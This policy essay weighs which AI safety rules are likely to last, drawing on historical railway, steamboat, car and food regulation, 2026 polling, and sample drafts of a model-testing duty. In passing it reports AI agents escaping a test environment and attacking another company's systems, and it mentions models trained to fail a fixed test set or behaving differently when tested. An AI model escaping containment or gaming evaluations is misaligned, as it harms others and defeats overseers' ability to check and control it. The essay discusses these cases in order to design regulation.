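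The best argument against this pessimistic forecast is that people might come to see AI's danger as more like that of nuclear weapons than cars. The sponsors say the prison terms they propose are similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which have not provoked a popular movement for repeal. Some industry leaders also want to slow down. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He and Altman have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

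A temporary pause only has to last until its purpose is met, so whether it would survive twenty years is the wrong test. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the regulator was ready, not on a fixed date, which would give developers an unusual reason to want the regulator funded and staffed quickly. A company that paused alone would struggle to keep it up for long. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

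### How well the historical comparison holds

AI is changing faster than road engines did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Britain's 20 mph limit lasted 27 years, but a comparable limit on AI might be outdated in three. This is a strong reason to doubt that fixed numerical limits will last, but a much weaker reason to doubt that duties such as reporting accidents will, because they do not depend on a machine's speed.

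Railways are a better comparison for AI than cars, because only a handful of companies make the most capable models, whereas cars soon had a great many owners. Inspectors could write to every railway company and check its progress, and the companies eventually complied. Having few developers makes an AI rule easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for the developers to organise against the rule. The number of developers who can reach a given level of ability may grow, which would make enforcement harder. If training with 10²⁶ calculations costs $31 million in 2029, many more organisations will be able to afford it.

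A county could stop a traction engine at its boundary, but people can use an AI model hosted in another country over the internet, or copy one that its developer has published. Rules on selling AI can still work, because most large developers want American and European customers. Rules on training are harder to enforce when the training happens in another country. A national ban on more capable systems would be considerably more likely to last than forecast if the United States and China both adopted it, and even less likely if only one did.

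The most serious difference is that some AI disasters might leave nobody able to learn from them. Many of the older safety rules that lasted were passed after deadly accidents. Congress could strengthen the steamboat law in 1852 and again in 1871 because each explosion killed a limited number of people. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, told its sponsors that the "most likely outcome" of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he is right, legislators cannot wait for an AI equivalent of the Armagh rail disaster before they act.

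They may still learn from smaller incidents. The escape of OpenAI's agents did limited damage and led the company to pause part of its work. But the Armagh railway had a similar earlier warning and did not act on it.

One reply to these differences is that earlier technologies also seemed exceptional. Electricity could kill through a wire that looked harmless, and cars moved faster than any horse. People who called for unusual restrictions on each were often wrong about how much restriction was needed. AI companies also compare AI to earlier technologies. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, introduce their plans for AI by describing how electricity reached rural American towns in the 1920s.

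The reply is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that this time is different, but it is much weaker against a specific, checkable difference. For example, no traction engine broke out of a test yard and attacked another company's works for two days, and no boiler helped to design the next one. The survival of past societies also doesn't show that every technology will allow a second attempt. If AI does not, the forecasts of which rules will last could still be correct, but the cheap, familiar duties at the top of the list might last without preventing the first disaster.

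## What the record implies for people who want AI safety rules

The duties most likely to last, such as reporting incidents, are also among the least restrictive. People who want AI safety rules therefore have to decide how much strictness to give up for a rule that is more likely to last. They also have to choose when to act, how to word the rule and which legislature to approach.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

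In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators should wait because they cannot know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, because large companies will shape the rules, and because the rules will be hard to update. He would let people innovate freely and have courts deal with any harm under general law. Defamation law, for example, has never required a human author. A court can already hold a company liable if a design defect causes its chatbot to publish a damaging falsehood, or if the company leaves the falsehood up after learning of it.

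One of Dickinson's examples is the elevator. Courts judged early elevator owners by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, but legislators added detailed rules that now look silly. Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that went faster than about two miles an hour. But Dickinson also cites statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are now standard equipment. The example is therefore a better argument against fussy rules about operators than against safety statutes in general.

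His other main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish people who hacked into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. After that, employees who broke an office policy on computer use risked prosecution, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021. The law's history is a good warning about broad definitions, but the courts took 25 years to correct the problem.

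Liability under general law cannot deal with the worst disasters, and general law can also leave important questions open for a long time. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes two legal scholars who found that no court had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. Software companies and their customers had mostly settled such matters by contract or out of court.

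The argument for acting early is partly that early rules can set up institutions that gather evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends building safety into the first rules for the technology and adopting policies that generate evidence. Britain's railways are a good precedent. Parliament asked little of railway companies in 1840, but it began a system of official supervision, and by 1889 inspectors had decades of accident reports to show which brakes were needed. The same precedent shows the drawback of building up rules slowly, since the process took 49 years.

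Early decisions can be hard to undo even when they are not written into statute. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that Europe's first technical standards for AI will set precedents that will be hard to reverse in later revisions. Those standards follow a method designed for products that don't change after sale, such as lifts, so it suits AI agents less well. If safety advocates wait, others may settle the terms first, but any mistakes the advocates make early may last just as long.

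The two sides disagree less about reporting duties than about technical limits. A reporting duty produces the evidence that Dickinson wants legislators to wait for, though he would probably still object to a new statute. Collingridge's dilemma is much harder to avoid when setting a limit on what a model may do. The case for setting one early depends on how likely the first serious harm is to be irreversible.

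### Whether a bad rule discredits later ones

Some supporters of regulation worry that a badly drafted AI law would make the next one harder to pass. Opponents do use old rules to argue against new ones. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American think tank AEI, uses the man with the red flag as a warning against precautionary AI rules. It describes the flag as a rule for petrol cars in both Europe and the United States, although Parliament dropped it for England in 1878, before such cars existed. The Trump administration also kept citing Colorado's 2024 Act after the state repealed it.

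It is harder to find a case in which a discredited rule prevented a better one. Parliament introduced number plates and driving licences only seven years after it freed cars from the locomotive rules. California passed SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Britain's discredited 20 mph limit came closest to doing lasting damage, because after its repeal cars in towns had no speed limit for about four years. Morrison had other reasons for rejecting a higher limit, so the old rule's bad reputation explains only part of that gap. The delay mattered to the people killed by cars in those years, and a similar delay could matter more with AI because it changes so fast.

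### Asking for a strict rule or a modest one

Advocates who ask for a strict rule can give up parts of it in negotiation. California and New York both dropped their bans on risky releases but kept requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Nobody knows whether a milder bill in 2024 would have passed intact or been weakened further, so these cases do not show that asking for a stricter rule produces a stronger law.

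Freitas-Groff's referendum study suggests that passing a measure makes it much more likely to be law decades later, which is a reason to pass even a modest rule. But a modest rule could satisfy the public without protecting it.

Keith Lindsey's law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, describes how the U.S. Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required honest labels but did not require medicines to be safe or to work. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims about a medicine's effects, so a company could still promise to cure cancer as long as it listed the ingredients correctly. Congress replaced the Act in 1938, and drug companies now have to prove that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. Supporters of modest first steps can cite the stronger law that eventually followed, though critics can object that it took 32 years.

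In the same year, Congress passed the much stricter Meat Inspection Act, which put federal inspectors inside slaughterhouses and packing plants and is still in force in amended form. The largest meatpackers opposed inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened their customers and Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Lindsey treats this as a warning about industry influence, since the other costs of compliance fell hardest on small firms. But it is also evidence that a strict rule can last if the public pays for it and companies gain customers' trust. Western steamboat owners accepted stricter inspections in 1852 on similar terms. Advocates of AI testing could ask for a publicly funded laboratory for the same reason.

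### Numbers, regulators and expiry dates

Lindsey concludes from the older laws that legislators need technical expertise, that one central body should oversee enforcement, and that someone should revise the rules regularly. He suggests borrowing from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to managers elsewhere.

He criticises SB 1047 both for fixing its cost threshold and for leaving important details to an agency. These criticisms seem to conflict, but the older laws suggest a way to reconcile them. Delegating to separate steamboat inspectors failed after 1838, but it worked for American railway brakes, where a single regulator could raise a minimum that Congress had already set.

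Slowness is a serious objection to relying on a regulator. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, with exceptions for emergencies and military matters, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that AI will plausibly advance faster than this process. Dickinson adds that agencies write rules cautiously because they expect to be sued. A regulator can also loosen a numerical limit as easily as tighten it. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the regulator tighten a limit quickly but requiring a hearing and published reasons before it loosens one.

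Dickinson would avoid numbers where possible and use broad standards such as "reasonable care", which courts can apply to new facts. But a developer may not learn what such a standard requires until it loses a case. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of how regulators learn under the EU's AI Act, accepts some early uncertainty but says this does not justify deliberately vague requirements.

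Expiry clauses are another way to keep rules up to date. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, prefer general law to AI statutes, but they want any AI statute that legislators do pass to expire unless its supporters can show that it works. They would also delay a law's start until the government can enforce it, and require a formal review of its effects. They doubt that American politicians will have the patience for this.

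British experience gives little reason to think that expiry dates improve laws, since Parliament renewed the Motor Car Act for about 16 years without changing its speed limit. Expiry is also risky for safety advocates. A law that expires every three years must be renewed six times to last 20 years, and if each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the law has only about a 53 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.9⁶). Colorado's 2026 Act uses expiry in a way that suits advocates better, because the part that expires is the grace period for businesses.

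If a law is delayed until the government is ready, companies that dislike it have little reason to help finish the standards it depends on. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules partly because the technical standards were late. An AI law could include a fallback, as the American coupler law did, by setting a temporary test that applies from a fixed date if nobody has written a better one.

### State laws or a federal one

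States can act while Congress is deadlocked, and a law in one large state can change what companies do everywhere. Dickinson and Frazier consider this a danger, citing California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and led manufacturers to use flame retardants that may be toxic. An advocate could see it as an opportunity if the state gets the rule right.

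The steamboat record supports federal law, since state inspections did little for boats that crossed state lines. Frontier model developers also operate across state lines, and few states could afford a large team of expert evaluators.

The main risk of a federal law is preemption. If Congress replaced the state laws with one federal rule, a single later vote could remove all the protection. A federal minimum that lets states go further would avoid this, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules. Such a minimum is also closer to what voters say they want. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passed federal rules, another 20 per cent would let them do so indefinitely, and 16 per cent would bar them from doing so.

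### What public support is worth

American polls show broad support for AI rules, although the figures depend on the question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report opinions on the pace of development. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a similar question.

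*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers proposals for specific duties.

| Date | Question, in brief | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster | Vigers and Lall |
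| February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly | Pew Research Center |
| July 2026 | Do you support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% yes | Verasight |
| July 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% yes | Verasight |
| September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Labow |
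| October 2026 | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% yes | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin |
| October 2026 | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less | Navigator Research |

Some polls are less lopsided. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that only half of voters in a September survey thought AI was moving too fast. But in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found in April that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

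Using AI has not turned people against regulation so far. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73 per cent of daily users thought the government was doing too little, a share only slightly below the average. Cars were different, probably because drivers had to obey the speed limit themselves, while most proposed AI safety rules apply to developers. Users might feel differently about a rule that made their own AI tools slower or less capable.

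Most Americans also have higher priorities than AI. Navigator Research found that the share who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. Legislators can disappoint voters on a low-priority issue without losing many votes.

No comparable polls exist for most of the older rules, but a few votes show that public support protected a rule when the supporters had the final decision and still agreed after hearing the other side. Graubünden's voters kept their ban on cars for years because they could overrule the cantonal parliament. Prince Edward Island's government opened the roads to cars despite a large vote against it, and support for speed governors in Cincinnati shrank between the petition and the ballot. American voters rarely have the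 final decision on AI laws. Most of them wanted stricter rules in 2025, but New York still removed its ban on risky releases.

Public attention helps a bill pass, but Freitas-Groff found that policies that attracted more attention were somewhat less likely to persist. Advocates may do best to use public attention to pass a law, then rely on officials, auditors and courts to keep it working after news coverage fades.

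### Preparing texts for use after an incident

Legislators sometimes have only a few weeks after a disaster when opponents find it hard to object. British officials had their conditions for brakes ready long before the Armagh collision, but Congress had no boiler test ready when it passed the weak steamboat law of 1838.

The argument against drafting rules in advance is that a frightened legislature will pass whatever is ready. Dickinson describes how American comic books came under attack in 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed them for juvenile crime. Senators held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship to avoid regulation. The code restricted comics for decades based on weak evidence. That risk is a good reason to publish a draft early, so that engineers and opponents can find its mistakes before anyone is in a hurry.

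A prepared text is useful only if investigators can find out what went wrong, so incident reporting needs to come first. Voluntary reporting may not be enough. Many companies joined a federal programme for sharing information on cyber threats, but few contributed anything useful, according to CSIS. Aviation has done better with a system in which airlines and manufacturers send reports to a non-profit research organisation, which shares them without naming the company. AI developers might report near misses more honestly under a similar arrangement, but the public would learn less about which companies had the most.

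### Drafting a testing duty in two ways

Suppose a legislator wants developers to test frontier models before release. A brittle rule might read: "No one may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations if it answers more than 20 per cent of the questions in Schedule 1 correctly." Schedule 1 would list 400 questions about making weapons.

A more durable version might read: "The developer of a frontier model must test it for serious risks to life before release and after any major change. The regulator must define frontier models, publish the test methods, and review the definition and methods every year. An independent evaluator must check the results. The regulator may delay a release that poses an unacceptable risk."

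| | Brittle version | Durable version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fixed compute threshold | Regulator's definition, reviewed yearly |
| Test | Fixed list of questions | Methods that the regulator can change |
| When the developer tests | Once, before release | Before release and after major changes |
| What stops a release | A failing score | A decision by the regulator |
| Safety it gives up | Misses efficient models and new dangers | Loses the automatic stop |

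The brittle version could work very well at first. Developers would know exactly what to do, and an industry-friendly regulator could not excuse them. But developers could train a model to fail those 400 questions but still help with others. The rule would also miss dangerous models trained with less computing than the threshold. Lindsey gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that used about 3 per cent of the threshold amount and beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of ability.

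The durable kind of rule can adapt as the technology changes, but how well it protects people depends on the regulator. An agency with a small budget or a political leader who wants faster releases could interpret "unacceptable risk" so narrowly that a developer could test a model, publish an alarming result and release the model anyway.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests a way to make such a duty firmer. A public process would decide how often a high-risk AI system may fail, and the developer would have to show that its system met that figure, by whatever means it liked. But low failure rates take a lot of testing to demonstrate. If a system passes every one of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the one-in-a-billion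 standard used in aviation would take about three billion. These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when tested. Such testing can rule out common failures but gives little evidence about very rare catastrophes.

A legislator could combine the two versions by keeping the fixed test and threshold in force until the regulator replaced them with something at least as protective. The law would then set a minimum standard even if the regulator did nothing. Such a bill would probably be harder to pass than the durable version alone, because companies would have to accept both the automatic stop and the regulator's discretion.

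### How much durability is worth

Removing the regulator's power to delay a release would probably make the durable version last even longer, because developers would have little left to oppose. A rule can last because it constrains little. The original British driving licence, for example, lasted 30 years but kept hardly any incompetent drivers off the road. A strict rule can last too, as Mackinac's car ban has, but the conditions there are unusually favourable.

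An advocate should therefore judge a rule both by how much it reduces the danger each year and by how long it lasts. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. A strict rule that halves the danger but lasts only five years before legislators repeal it lowers the total risk by about 2.5 percentage points. A mild rule that cuts the danger by 5 per cent and lasts 20 years lowers the total risk by about one point, so the strict rule is better.

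The answer changes if the danger comes later. If there is no risk in the first five years and 1 per cent a year in the next 15, the strict rule achieves nothing and the mild one still lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. So people who expect very dangerous systems within a few years should push for strict rules now and worry less about repeal. There is more reason to start with reporting duties and a competent regulator if such systems are expected in the 2040s, as long as the law also makes it easy to add stricter rules before they are needed.
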